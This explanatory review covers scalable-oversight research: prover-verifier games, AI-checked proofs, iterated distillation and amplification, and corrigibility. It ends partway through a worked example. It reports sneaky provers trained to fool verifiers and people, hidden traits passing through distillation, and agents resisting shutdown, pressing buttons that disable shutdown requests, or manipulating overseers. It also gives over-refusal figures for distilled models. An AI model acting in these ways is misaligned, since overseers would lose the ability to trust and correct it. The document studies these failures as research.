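Kirchner and colleagues wanted solutions that a weaker system could check, which they defined as meeting two conditions. Completeness means that the prover, the model that writes solutions, produces correct ones that the verifier accepts. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every incorrect solution, even from a prover trying to fool it. To train for both, they had one large model act as a helpful prover, rewarded for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and as a sneaky prover, rewarded for incorrect solutions that convince it. The verifier was a small model whose initial training took about a thousandth of the computing power used for the prover's.

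They also proved that the two conditions hold exactly at the Stackelberg equilibria of this game in which the verifier moves first. If the verifier accepted even one wrong solution, the sneaky prover would switch to it and the verifier would score worse, so a verifier that moves first does best by accepting no wrong solutions. The proof allows the provers to be any functions, and Kirchner and colleagues gave no guarantee that training real models would reach the equilibrium.

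Training alternated between the verifier and the prover. In each round, the verifier learned to tell correct from incorrect solutions, using examples from the starting model and all earlier provers. The prover then trained against this verifier. A trick that worked in one round went into the verifier's training data for the next, so the sneaky prover had to look for a different one. An answer key determined which solutions were correct at every stage.

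A solution's reward depends partly on how its score compares with the scores of other solutions to the same problem. Suppose the helpful prover writes four solutions and the verifier scores them 3, 1, 0 and −2, which average 0.5. The first is 2.5 above average and earns 2.5 if its answer is correct. The second earns 0.5 if correct and −0.5 if not. The last two are below average, so each earns −1 whether or not it is correct. For the sneaky prover the signs are reversed, so a wrong solution that scores 3 earns 2.5.

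Kirchner and colleagues tried another reward that put correctness first, with a fixed penalty when the prover's answer did not suit its helpful or sneaky role, but it worked less well. They hypothesised that the helpful and sneaky solutions soon took on different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without learning to find errors.

The verifier's size also mattered:

| Verifier's computing power relative to the prover's | Result |
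|---|---|
| One ten-thousandth | Unstable training, and weak provers with hard-to-follow solutions |
| One thousandth to about one sixtieth | The verifier became harder to fool from round to round |
| Equal | The verifier did not become harder to fool, and the provers were accurate but hard to follow |

Kirchner and colleagues suspected that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself, though they could not rule out poorly chosen training settings as the explanation. If they are right, a weak verifier is not only cheaper to run but also harder to predict, and a developer who uses a copy of the prover as the verifier loses both advantages. Among the sizes that worked, larger verifiers were more robust. When they trained new attackers to fool each verifier, one with a hundredth of the prover's computing power resisted all of them after the first round,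 while one with a thousandth remained vulnerable to some until the last rounds.

### Tests with people, and the cost in accuracy

Seventy-five contractors then made 15,983 judgements of whether solutions were correct, with 45 seconds for each. They saw equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions and were not told whether their judgements were right. As training went on, they judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and more quickly. By the end, these solutions were as easy to judge as those of the starting model, which had learned from human-written derivations, and more of them were correct. The training therefore avoided the loss of legibility that the reward for correct answers had caused, but it did not raise legibility above the starting level.

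The evidence that tricks also transfer to people is weaker. In an earlier pilot, ten contractors became less accurate at judging the sneaky prover's solutions in later rounds. Kirchner and colleagues called the pilot potentially flawed because the contractors saw the rounds in order over about a month, so practice or fatigue could have affected the results. If the effect is real, the game also produces a model that is good at misleading people. They suggested using that model to train critics.

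The game kept a weak judge, and Kirchner and colleagues presented it as a candidate for overseeing models that surpass people. Unlike in debate, the verifier sees one solution at a time, so the helpful prover never points out the sneaky prover's error. The incentive to be truthful comes from the answer key, which determines which solutions the verifier should have accepted. Kirchner and colleagues expected the method to be less useful where such answers are too hard or expensive to collect, unless legibility learned on checkable problems carried over to others, which they did not test.

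OpenAI also reported that the game improved accuracy half as much as rewarding correctness alone, a shortfall known as the legibility tax. Kirchner and colleagues thought the tax might be avoidable, since they had made one text serve as both the model's working and its explanation. They suggested training one model to solve problems and a second to turn its working into something people can check. They also worried that training pressure on the working could encourage a model to hide its intent.

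Kim and Lee (2026) put this suggestion into practice in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. They trained a solver on school mathematics for correctness alone and then froze it. A translator learned to rewrite the solver's solutions for a small verifier, with a penalty whenever it changed the solver's answer. A sneaky version of the translator produced arguments for wrong answers.

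| Model | Accuracy on 1,024 test problems |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Single prover, trained in a similar way to that of Kirchner and colleagues | 22.3% |

The translator almost always kept the solver's answer, so the tax nearly disappeared. The comparison with a single prover is less convincing. Kim and Lee read the original gap as 60% against 80%, much smaller than the gap in their own experiment. They acknowledged that their single prover may have done badly because it could not reason before writing its proof. They also did not test the translations on people, though they observed that the translations became shorter and better structured.

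A translated proof can show that an answer is right, but not how the solver found it. Kirchner and colleagues had similarly distinguished legibility, which lets a reader verify a solution, from explainability, which concerns the model's actual reasoning. Amplification did not guarantee explainability either, since Christiano and colleagues expected a trained model to solve tasks quite differently from the way a person would split them up. For a school problem the difference hardly matters. But a person who wants to know why a model recommended a policy, and whether it had other aims, needs more than a valid argument written afterwards.

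### DeepSeekMath-V2 and the check on the checker

Kirchner and colleagues had an answer key, but proofs in ordinary language don't come with one, so a reader has to judge whether the argument is complete. Shao and colleagues trained a verifier to make this judgment. It writes an analysis of any problems it finds and scores the proof 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it has a fatal flaw.

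Shao and colleagues used human judgement at the start. They collected 17,503 contest problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a random sample. The verifier's reward was 1 minus the absolute difference between its score and the mathematician's, so if the verifier gave a proof 0.5 and the mathematician gave it 1, the reward was 0.5.

Under this reward, a verifier could correctly score a proof 0.5, invent an error to justify the score and still receive full reward. Mathematicians therefore also graded the verifier's analyses, and Shao and colleagues used these grades to train a meta-verifier, which checks whether the reported problems exist and justify the score. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade, so an invented error could reduce the reward to zero. The average grade for the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, although the meta-verifier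 itself gave those grades.

The third part is the generator, which writes a proof and then assesses it. Its reward is 0.76 times the verifier's score for the proof, plus 0.24 times a mark for the self-assessment. The table shows this reward, assuming the written analysis gets full marks whenever the generator's score for its proof matches the verifier's.

| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's score for its own proof | Reward |
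|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A generator gets a higher reward for admitting that a proof is bad than for claiming it is good, which Shao and colleagues present as a reward for acknowledging errors faithfully. But the reward counts only errors that the verifier finds. If the verifier misses a real flaw, the generator gets 1.00 for calling the proof perfect and 0.76 for reporting the flaw and scoring itself 0. The reward therefore encourages honesty only about flaws the verifier can detect.

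At first, mathematicians reviewed new proofs with the help of the verifier's analyses, but Shao and colleagues later automated this step. The verifier analysed each proof several times, and the meta-verifier voted on every problem it reported. A proof received a low score if the meta-verifier confirmed enough of these problems, and a score of 1 if it confirmed none. Shao and colleagues sent unclear cases to mathematicians or dropped them from the data set. In the last two rounds of training, this pipeline replaced human annotation entirely, and Shao and colleagues say that its labels agreed with expert judgement in quality checks.

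This arrangement resembles amplification more than grading against an answer key does, because many runs of the current model combine into a stronger overseer whose verdicts train the next model. However, Shao and colleagues do not cite the 2018 amplification proposal, and their last rounds left out the person who coordinates the copies of the model in that proposal. Humans influenced those rounds through the written grading rules and through earlier training on the mathematicians' scores.

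The results show that this can work for mathematics. The final model attempts a problem many times, checks its own proofs and revises them until one passes 64 checks in a row or it runs out of attempts. Mathematicians graded its best proofs and found complete solutions to five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO. On the 2024 Putnam, an American competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human contestant scored 90. These grades are stronger evidence than the comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on another set of problems, which DeepSeek's own verifier graded.

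Passing 64 checks is strong evidence only if the checks can find the flaw. If the checks were independent and each had a 5% chance of spotting it, all 64 would miss it about 4% of the time. If the model cannot recognise that kind of error, 64 checks are no better than one. The danger is greater because the same model writes and checks the proofs. Mathematicians could detect such a blind spot in contest proofs because they largely agree on what a complete proof is. An automated verifier for medical advice or public policy would lack that safeguard, since experts in those fields often disagree about values as well as facts.

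### Deep Cogito's iterated distillation and amplification

The San Francisco company Deep Cogito uses the name of the 2018 method as well as its structure. In *Cogito v1 Preview* (2025), it announced language models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, built on Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen and trained with "Iterated Distillation and Amplification (IDA)". The company calls IDA an alignment strategy, but the evidence in the announcement consists of benchmark comparisons with other models.

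Deep Cogito amplifies the model's own thinking. In the amplification step, the model spends more computation on a question by reasoning at length, verifying answers or sampling several responses. In the distillation step, the company trains the model to reach the better result directly. Deep Cogito says that this produces gains in most tasks and that it uses the method in all domains, including those without verifiable answers.

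The 2018 version of amplification strengthens a human overseer, whereas Deep Cogito, in its version, sees the overseer's intelligence as a limit and wants a training signal that avoids this limit. The company's published descriptions don't mention anyone splitting up the questions, combining the answers or approving the result before distillation.

Deep Cogito's *Cogito v2 Preview* (2025) compares the method to AlphaGo, and VentureBeat reports a similar comparison by the company's co-founder Drishan Arora. But Go has rules that determine the winner, and there are no such rules for judging answers to open-ended questions. Deep Cogito does not say if a person, a program or the model itself decides whether longer reasoning gave a better answer to these questions. If the model decides, the loop can reinforce the model's existing preferences.

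People may still have a part. In the second announcement, Deep Cogito says it spent less than $3.5 million on all eight models, including "synthetic and human data generation", but does not say what the people did. RLVR usually scores only the final output, but the company also gave its largest model, with 671 billion parameters, a training signal for the thinking process. It says this discouraged the model from "meandering", and reports reasoning 60% shorter than that of DeepSeek R1, a leading open model at the time. The latest release listed in LLM Reference's catalogue entry *Deep Cogito* is Cogito v2.1, from November 2025.

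In its second announcement, Deep Cogito acknowledges that developers need techniques for reliably supervising systems much smarter than humans. However, its published evidence covers its models' capabilities and includes no test of whether their values or intentions stayed the same through the cycles.

### The "universal verifier"

In 2025, press reports described a "universal verifier" at OpenAI, a language model that uses various sources to check and grade another model's answers. The reports said it helped OpenAI extend reinforcement learning to tasks that are hard to verify, and some traced it to the prover-verifier games. If that were confirmed, it would be the clearest case of a safety technique becoming a main source of capability gains.

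OpenAI's researchers have confirmed only part of this. Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* introduces an interview with Alex Wei, Sheryl Hsu and Noam Brown, whose model reached gold-medal level on IMO problems. According to the introduction, they used general-purpose reinforcement learning on hard-to-verify tasks and no formal verification tools. That supports the reported aim but does not establish what graded the proofs or where the grader came from. The Decoder reported AI critic Gary Marcus's complaint that such results are hard to interpret without openness about the method.

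The reported design also does not fit the prover-verifier games very well. Kirchner and colleagues made the verifier much weaker than the prover so that the prover would have to write clearly. A verifier that researches each answer gains strength from its sources, and developers could use it to raise accuracy without making answers easier for people to follow. The design is closer to the language-model judges that developers already use to supply rewards. DeepSeekMath-V2 shows that a trained verifier can produce gold-medal results without a prover-verifier game.

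If OpenAI did start from the 2024 method, it would have needed a way to train without the answer key. Kirchner and colleagues proposed two for future research. A developer could train on many kinds of checkable problems and hope that the verifier's skill carries over to the rest, or could replace the key with signals such as agreement among a model's answers. The Decoder described the first as a hope that researchers still rely on outside tightly verifiable domains. The second can reward a mistake that the model makes consistently.

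## Whether alignment survives distillation

The central assumption in the safety case for amplification is that distillation preserves alignment. Deep Cogito has published no evidence for it. Since 2025, researchers have measured what a student model inherits when it learns from a teacher model's outputs. They have mostly studied ordinary distillation, which developers use to get a smaller or cheaper model.

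### The induction and its critics

The argument for amplification is an induction in which a person, H, trains a first model, A₀, then H and copies of A₀ train A₁, and so on, with each step preserving alignment.

*Iterated Distillation and Amplification* limits distillation to "narrow" training methods, which should introduce no new behaviours. Examples are imitation and rewarding each of the model's choices according to how reasonable a person finds it. A reader commenting on the essay argued that the scheme is safe with imitation but unsafe if the overseer supplies a reward for the model to maximise, which makes judge hacking possible.

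In *Prize for probable problems* (2018), Christiano offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed. He listed several ways it might fail: amplification might magnify some errors that are hard to control, corrigibility might be too hard to learn or might not survive amplification, and it might be impossible to guarantee a safety property in the worst case. One commenter replied that strong AI is itself an extreme situation in which a model's behavior is hard to test, so even the first round might fail to preserve alignment in the cases that matter most.

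In *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* (2018), AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong had "no real objections" to the distillation step, since he thought only experiments could show whether it works. He objected to "preserving" alignment, because a system may be harmless only while it is weak. A spam filter is aligned with its users as long as it cannot influence who sends or receives messages. In amplification, each new model takes on harder tasks and has more options. Suppose A₀ can only propose meeting times, while A₁ can also write to the client's colleagues. A₀ never lied to a colleague, but it had no way to contact one. The induction shows at most that A₁ behaves well on A₀'s tasks with A₀'s options.

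Christiano used the word in a stronger sense, in which an aligned model also judges its successors in a way that preserves alignment. This repairs the induction, but H must then confirm that the first model has this ability, which is much harder than checking its work on everyday tasks. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) thought more broadly that Christiano's answer to one objection tended to make another difficulty worse, and he saw no version of the scheme in which every part worked at once.

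If Armstrong is right that whether distillation preserves alignment is a matter for experiment, there are still three separate questions to test: whether the student copies behaviour that researchers can measure in the teacher, whether it picks up traits that nobody can see in the training data, and whether it behaves well on inputs unlike that data.

### Behaviour on standard tests

*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compares four models that learned to reason from a stronger teacher, DeepSeek-R1, with ordinary instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow requests. The four students have 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The table gives averages for each group.

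| Test | Instruction-tuned models | Distilled models |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses harmful requests | 80% | 20% |
| Toxicity when continuing a text | 17.7% | 20.3% |
| Gives stereotyped answers | 4.9% | 10.5% |
| Refuses to answer simple moral questions | 0.5% | 32.0% |
| Refuses questions about events after its training | 24.5% | 8.2% |
| Leaks private details, after examples that encourage it | 96.5% | 49.7% |
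| Leaks private details, after examples of refusing | 22.4% | 5.1% |

The distilled models did worse on most of these tests but much better on privacy. Their toxicity stayed closer to the baseline than that of models trained to imitate written reasoning, which reached 41.9%, or models trained to reason with reinforcement learning, which reached 31.4%.

Kini and colleagues did not test DeepSeek-R1 itself, so whether the students copied their teacher cannot be determined from their figures. A student that gives twice as many stereotyped answers as an instruction-tuned model may have learned this behavior from the teacher, or it may have lost a restraint that the teacher had. In amplification, the first would mean that distillation accurately copied a flawed overseer, and the second that it failed to preserve a sound one.

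Kini and colleagues also proposed using the statistical drift of a model's answers from the baseline's as an early warning. On the toxicity prompts, a small distilled model had drifted slightly further than one trained by reinforcement learning. Yet the distilled models were on average much less toxic, so drift is at best a rough guide.

*Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) used OpenAI's o1-mini as the teacher. Jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, succeeded against o1-mini 3.1% of the time. The paper suggests that distillation magnified small flaws like these into notable failures in the students. It also offers a rival explanation, that further training can weaken safeguards even when the data is entirely harmless. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) found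 that students' safety depended on which teacher they had, but that larger and more capable teachers did not always produce safer students. A more capable overseer in an amplification loop would therefore not guarantee a better-aligned successor.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that a student model can learn a teacher's trait from data unrelated to that trait, an effect they called subliminal learning. In their main experiment, a teacher instructed to love owls wrote sequences of numbers. The researchers filtered out anything that referred to the trait, then trained a student that started as the same model on the remaining numbers. The student came to prefer owls too, although it never saw the instruction.

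Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. The instruction shifts the teacher's internal activity in a roughly constant direction, called a steering vector, which affects everything the teacher writes, including its choice of numbers. As the student learns to produce the same numbers, its own activity shifts in nearly the same direction, and this shift makes the student fond of owls too. When they removed the shift from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, nearly all of the effect disappeared, and when they reversed the shift in the trained student, more than half of the trait-related behaviour did.

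This also explains why the effect is strongest when teacher and student start from the same model. Different models represent concepts differently, so a student built on another model doesn't pick up the teacher's traits from the numbers. There may be exceptions, since *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites recent work that found transfer between different models when the teacher's prompts covered a wide range of subjects.

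Amplification could easily create the conditions for subliminal learning, because a developer would naturally train each model from its predecessor or from the same starting model. A person who read all the training answers might find nothing wrong with them. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that hidden traits still pass between models when the training text is faithfully paraphrased, and even when it contradicts the trait, and concludes that filtering by meaning may not be enough.

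The effect is also fragile. Blank and colleagues found it only with low-rank training (LoRA), which leaves the model's original parameters unchanged and trains a small add-on. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), the effect grew and then shrank as the add-on got larger, and it vanished when training changed all the parameters. Developers who train all the parameters may therefore avoid the problem. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's models, but OpenAI does not publish how its fine-tuning service works, so their result does not settle whether commercial training is exposed.

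Developers have some defences if they know which trait to look for. Liu, Dong and Fan (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, limited how far a student could move along the direction of a known trait, which cut the transfer of malicious responses from 29.55% to 6.45% with little loss of performance on the main task. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) points out that existing prevention methods require knowing the trait. Knowing the teacher's trait may still mislead developers, because *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found, in experiments with 30 favourite colours, that a student could pick up a preference for a related colour more strongly than for the teacher's own.

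### Inputs unlike the training data

The fragility that makes hidden traits less likely also makes them harder to find. Nief and colleagues trained students with one system prompt (the standing instruction given to a model before a conversation) and tested them with others. One student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers about favourite animals under the training prompt and in 12.9% with no system prompt, compared with 8.9% before training. Another, trained under a prompt that named it ChatGPT, mentioned wolves in 97.9% of answers under that prompt and in 0.9% under the model's usual one. A tester who used only the usual prompt would have missed the trait.

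Distillation can also weaken safety training when the data have nothing to do with safety. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026), students that already refused harmful requests learned harmless tasks from a teacher. They improved at the tasks but complied with harmful requests more often. The prompt template, a fixed text that surrounds each training question, made this decline in safety worse. All of these experiments used low-rank training, though the paper says full training would probably have a similar effect.

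In amplification, too, if the overseer H and the copies of the model spend a round on transport planning, the training data may contain no case in which someone tries to correct or stop the model. The student could then match every answer about transport but no longer accept correction.

### Rare behaviour and the order of training

Developers who want a small, aligned model can align a large model and then distil it, or distil first and align the small one. Distilling first costs less, but Cha and Cho (2025) argue in *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* that it fails for rare but desirable behaviour, because distillation keeps a model's common responses and tends to drop its rare ones.

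Standard alignment methods penalise a model for moving away from a reference model, usually the version that training started from. In one common method, the penalty for a response is β × log(p/q), where p is the response's current probability, q is its probability under the reference model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose developers want to raise a response's probability to 10%. If the large model gives it a probability of 1 in 1,000, the penalty is 4.6β. If distillation has cut that to 1 in a million, the penalty is 11.5β. Distillation also makes the response harder to find. In 10,000 samples, the large model would produce it about ten times, while the small model would have only a 1% chance of producing it at all.

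Cha and Cho first tested this on artificial data in which eight clusters of points stood for the possible behaviours. The larger model covered six clusters and the distilled model three or four, and the goal of alignment was to make the model produce points from one chosen cluster. Over 20 runs per setting, aligning before distilling gave higher rewards and more consistent results in almost every case. They found the same pattern when distilling a language model with 360 million parameters into one with 135 million, though with only three runs each.

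"Alignment" in this work means training towards any chosen target. In the language experiment, the reward was the probability that another small model assigned to a sentence, so the result is about how training works, not about safety. Amplification also mixes the two orders of alignment and distillation. H's judgement enters before each distillation, as Cha and Cho recommend, but the distilled model then becomes the starting point for the next round. If a round drops a rare habit, such as asking H before an irreversible step, it may be hard to restore in the next round. H could write the missing examples by hand, and pure imitation doesn't penalise moving away from the reference model, but someone would first have to notice that the habit was gone.

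### Leaving unwanted traits behind

Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation* argues that if distillation loses some behaviour, developers might use it to remove behaviour they don't want. To build a strong model, developers may have to train it in settings where it learns to cheat for reward. They can then distil it on tasks that exercise its abilities but don't elicit the unwanted behaviour.

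*SafeSteer* (2026) is a modest example. The researchers pushed the teacher towards refusing, and it turned down nearly all of 805 harmless requests. The student learned the teacher's safety features but refused harmless requests no more often than the original model had.

Subliminal learning is the obvious threat to this plan, because bad habits could pass through the carefully chosen tasks. According to a discussion on Redwood Research's blog, either outcome could be useful, since a student that inherits a teacher's hidden misalignment might be easier to catch, and one that does not could replace the teacher. But developers would need a way to tell the two apart, and a student whose bad behaviour appears only under certain prompts would look like a safe replacement. One participant in the discussion thought it "pretty unlikely" that an aligned teacher would produce a misaligned student,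 but this was a guess, and the induction depends on it.

### Ten rounds at 99%

Small losses could add up over many rounds of distillation. Suppose each round keeps 99% of some desired behaviour, such as admitting a mistake whenever H would want to know about it. About 90% (0.99¹⁰) remains after ten rounds, and about 37% after 100. This assumes that every round loses 1% of what is left and that nothing restores it. Other assumptions give very different results.

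| What happens in each round | Behaviour left after ten rounds |
|---|---|
| A fresh 1% disappears | 90% |
| The same 1% of cases fails every time | 99% |
| A fresh 1% disappears, and H repairs half of all losses before the next round | 98% |
| The share lost doubles, from 1% to 2% to 4% and so on | None (it is gone by the eighth round) |

The same cases might fail every time because successive models share a weakness, such as a kind of question they all misread. Christiano hoped that corrigibility would allow such failures to be repaired.

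Armstrong described how losses of alignment could instead accelerate. Suppose H asks many copies of a model for a plan and stops as soon as one looks good. Distillation then favours models that produce plans H accepts quickly. After a few more rounds, he argued, the models would be very good at manipulating H, and H would have only those models to help detect the manipulation.

Errors can also accumulate within a single round. If the combined system splits a question into 50 parts and each copy has an independent 1% chance of a bad answer, the chance of at least one bad answer is about 39%. Whether that spoils the result depends on how H combines the answers. A total cost may still be usable if one estimate is bad, but a security review may fail if it misses a single hole.

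*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) distinguishes subliminal learning, which researchers study over a single distillation, from model collapse, in which models degrade over repeated rounds of training on other models' output. The comparisons of safety behaviour described above also cover only one distillation. To find out which row of the table is most accurate, researchers could distil a model ten times in a row and repeat the tests of refusal, honesty and willingness to accept correction after each round.

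## Whether humans can still correct the system

Distillation can lose good behaviour without anyone noticing, and Christiano relied on corrigibility, a model's willingness to be inspected and corrected, to limit the damage. He expected corrigibility because of how approval-seeking agents choose their actions and what they pass on to their successors.

### Agents that seek approval

Almost any goal gives an AI system a reason to resist correction, because being changed or switched off makes the system less likely to reach the goal. Christiano thought that an approval-directed agent, which takes whatever action its overseer would rate most highly, would be an exception. Arbital's *Approval directed agents* calls the agent Arthur and the overseer Hugh. If Hugh presses the off button, Arthur stops because Hugh wants it to, without needing a special rule about off buttons. If Arthur considers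 hiding a mistake from Hugh, it drops the plan because it predicts that Hugh would object.

For this to work, Arthur has to use Hugh's present judgement. An agent that maximised the rating Hugh eventually gives would gain by deceiving him or changing his mind. *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026), an essay drawing on a 2018 discussion by the researcher Abram Demski, gives the example of a plan to brainwash the overseer. A brainwashed Hugh would approve of the plan, but Hugh as he is now would not, so an approval-directed agent rejects it.

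In *Corrigibility*, Christiano contrasted this agent with one that shares Hugh's long-term values and accepts correction only because it expects correction to serve them. Suppose both want a hospital to run well, but the agent gives slightly more weight to cost than Hugh does. When Hugh tries to change its priorities, the agent expects the change to make the hospital worse by its own values, so even this small difference gives it a reason to stop him.

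The approval-directed agent does not need a precise model of Hugh. Christiano thought even a rough model would predict that Hugh doesn't want a machine to lie to him or ignore the off button. Yudkowsky objected that this prediction seems easy only to humans. Christiano replied that recognising whether a plan misleads someone is simpler than inventing a clever deception, so an agent that can invent one should also be able to recognise misleading plans.

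He set aside inputs unlike the training data, for which he thought adversarial training (searching for inputs that make the model fail and training on them) was the most plausible remedy. That is a large exception, because a model's willingness to accept correction could depend on the prompt. In the subliminal-learning experiments, a trait that appeared throughout a student model's answers under one prompt almost disappeared under another.

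### The broad basin

Christiano's second argument is about agents that build other agents. An agent with a fixed goal wants successors with the same goal, so it passes on any error in that goal. A corrigible agent may also misunderstand what Hugh wants, but it knows that he would like the misunderstanding fixed, so it builds a successor that is easier to correct. Christiano called corrigibility a "broad basin of attraction", a region from which systems tend to move towards the same acceptable outcome, so developers would only have to get close enough to corrigibility at the start.

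The basin would have to offset losses like those in the example of a model that loses a fresh 1% of some behaviour in every round of distillation. If the model and its overseers repair half of the accumulated loss before each new round, the loss levels off at about 2%. If they repair only a tenth, it levels off at about 9%. But distillation could also reduce the model's willingness to be repaired, and then the rate of repair would fall too.

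Christiano acknowledged that some small changes could push an agent out of the basin, and that developers would have to design agents for which such changes are unlikely. Yudkowsky worried that an AI system might seem corrigible while weaker than people, then behave in extreme ways once it became more intelligent and reconsidered the principle behind its corrigibility. Christiano disagreed because he expected corrigibility to shape how the agent reasons, leaving no explicit principle to reconsider. He granted that corrigibility learned this way could still fail on unfamiliar inputs.

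### Will corrigibility emerge by itself?

Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, credits Christiano as an influence in *0. CAST* (2024), the first post in his series "Corrigibility as Singular Target". He agrees that there may be a basin. But Christiano hoped that agents would pick up corrigibility along with other useful habits of reasoning, whereas Harms thinks that developers must train for it directly, as the agent's only goal.

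Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, give training examples that show why the two approaches could produce different agents. In one, a person tells the agent to throw away all the food in a pantry, and the agent donates the unexpired cans to a food bank. Many people would be pleased, but the paper counts this as a failure because the agent pursued an aim other than keeping the person able to correct it. In another, the agent finds a refrigerator door open. It closes the door, because the person can warm the food later but cannot unspoil it, and reports what it did.

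In most everyday cases, pleasing people and leaving them in control require the same action. An agent trained on approval could therefore learn to do either, and its developers would see the difference only in cases like the pantry. Harms also thinks combining corrigibility with another goal, such as curing cancer, is fragile because the other goal gives the agent reasons to resist shutdown.

His alternative has an obvious drawback. Another of the examples counts it as a failure when an agent refuses to write a pamphlet that denies the Holocaust. An agent with no values of its own behaves only as well as the person it obeys, so Potham and Harms call for certifying and auditing those people, and for technical limits on some harmful actions whatever they command.

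Potham and Harms present the basin as a hypothesis and propose testing whether corrigibility persists in models from 7 billion to over 70 billion parameters. In an interview with Rob Wiblin, recorded in October 2025, Harms said that essentially no empirical work had followed his proposal. He has also suggested that almost-corrigible systems might become less corrigible over time, since most goals give a system reason to resist correction. He does not know whether this tendency or the pull toward corrigibility would be stronger. His attempt to define corrigibility mathematically failed. Jeremy Gillen, a former MIRI researcher who debated him in *AI Corrigibility Debate*, doubts that the approach would make a superintelligent system behave better if developers had to get it right on an early try.

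*"Act-based approval-directed agents"* raises two practical difficulties with relying on approval. First, an advanced agent might consider billions or trillions of plans, far more than people could rate, so a learned imitation of the overseer would have to rate them, and its ratings may sometimes differ from the overseer's. Second, the imitation would be limited to what the overseer knows. If the agent is inventing a new technology and considers an approach the overseer has never heard of, the imitation cannot evaluate whether the plan is good.

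### When one model oversees the next

Amplification is meant to solve the second difficulty by making the overseer more capable as the agent improves. Arbital's essay describes Hugh, the human overseer, rating actions with the help of powerful computers, many assistants and a lot of time. Arthur, the agent, can also advise Hugh on how to be a better overseer, or "directly act as an overseer for his more powerful successor".

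Christiano has said that the goal is to design a process that keeps working without continual human effort. In 2020, a reader of his proposal asked what it means to say that "we" can correct the system if an AI is doing the overseeing. Someone suggested that people could still halt the process and demand a change to the algorithm, and that the system would let them. On this reading, "we" no longer check each answer but could step in, provided that something alerts us to the need.

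The quality of oversight then depends on the models, and Christiano proposed two safeguards against their mistakes. The first, reliability amplification, has several copies of a model answer each subquestion and check one another. If each copy independently gives a bad answer 1% of the time, a majority of three is wrong about 0.03% of the time. For a question split into 50 parts, majority voting would reduce the chance of at least one bad part from 39% to about 1.5%.

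However, copies of one model share weaknesses, so an input that fools one may fool them all. The second safeguard, security amplification, breaks long or complicated inputs into small pieces so that no copy sees enough at once to be fooled. It assumes that only complex inputs cause bad behaviour. The wolf-loving student gives reason to doubt this assumption, because the prompt that revealed its trait was short.

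### What people still check

A person may be able to approve a model's output without understanding it, and may understand it without being able to change the model. In the prover-verifier experiments, contractors had 45 seconds to approve a solution as right or reject it as wrong. Someone who follows a proof line by line understands why the answer is right, though not necessarily why the model produced it. Changing the model means stopping it, retraining it or replacing its goal. An operator can do any of these with very little understanding, but needs a great deal of it to judge when they are necessary.

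In the published training methods, people work mostly at the beginning and the end. They wrote the principles for Constitutional AI and scored the early proofs for DeepSeekMath-V2, and models did most of the judging after that. When a model also writes the rubrics, people may not even set the standard for a particular question. They can still approve the finished model, but they never saw most of the judgements that shaped it.

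Human review remains closer to the work in software development, at least at Anthropic, but it is under pressure there. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026) reports that human code review now limits the company's progress. Anthropic compared this to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that when one part of a process speeds up, the slowest remaining part sets the pace. If a change takes eight hours to write and two to review, a model that makes the writing ten times faster cuts the total from 10 hours to 2.8, and review takes up 71% of that. Speeding up the writing further could save at most another 48 minutes, so almost all the remaining savings would have to come from reviewing less carefully or letting a model do the review.

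The Decoder describes three futures that Anthropic has sketched. In the one Anthropic believes it is on, people keep control of the direction while AI makes them far more productive, so that a company of 100 could do the work of 10,000 or 100,000. If those 100 people spent a full eight-hour day on review, each would have about five minutes to check one worker's daily output if the company did the work of 10,000, and 29 seconds if it did the work of 100,000. They could choose goals and approve results but not understand most of what they approved. Anthropic also called for a verifiable global mechanism to slow or pause frontier development, which would preserve the ability to intervene even if people's understanding fell behind.

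### A goal that accepts updates

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026; ICML) proposes a method meant to keep humans able to change a system without relying on corrigibility to emerge. The method converts almost any goal into a version that gives the agent no reason to resist updates.

Hudson's example is an agent that must cross a grid to reach a target. One tile on the direct route sometimes triggers a shutdown request, and a button elsewhere disables such requests. If the developer does nothing, the agent takes the direct route and ignores any request. If the developer forbids ignoring requests, the agent detours to press the button. If the developer rewards the agent for obeying requests, it goes out of its way to trigger one.

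The transformation has four steps:

1. The developer lets the agent refuse any update at no cost. Pressing the button then becomes a waste of time.
2. For each possible action, a predictor estimates how much reward the agent would earn under its original goal if it took the action and refused all updates.
3. The agent's new reward is this estimate, plus a small bonus, δ, if it accepts updates.
4. The agent gets the reward when it chooses the action, before the action has any effect, and it cares only about this immediate reward.

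Suppose the direct route is worth 8 points if uninterrupted, the tile triggers a shutdown request half the time, and the detour reduces the score by one point. With δ = 0.1, the values are as follows.

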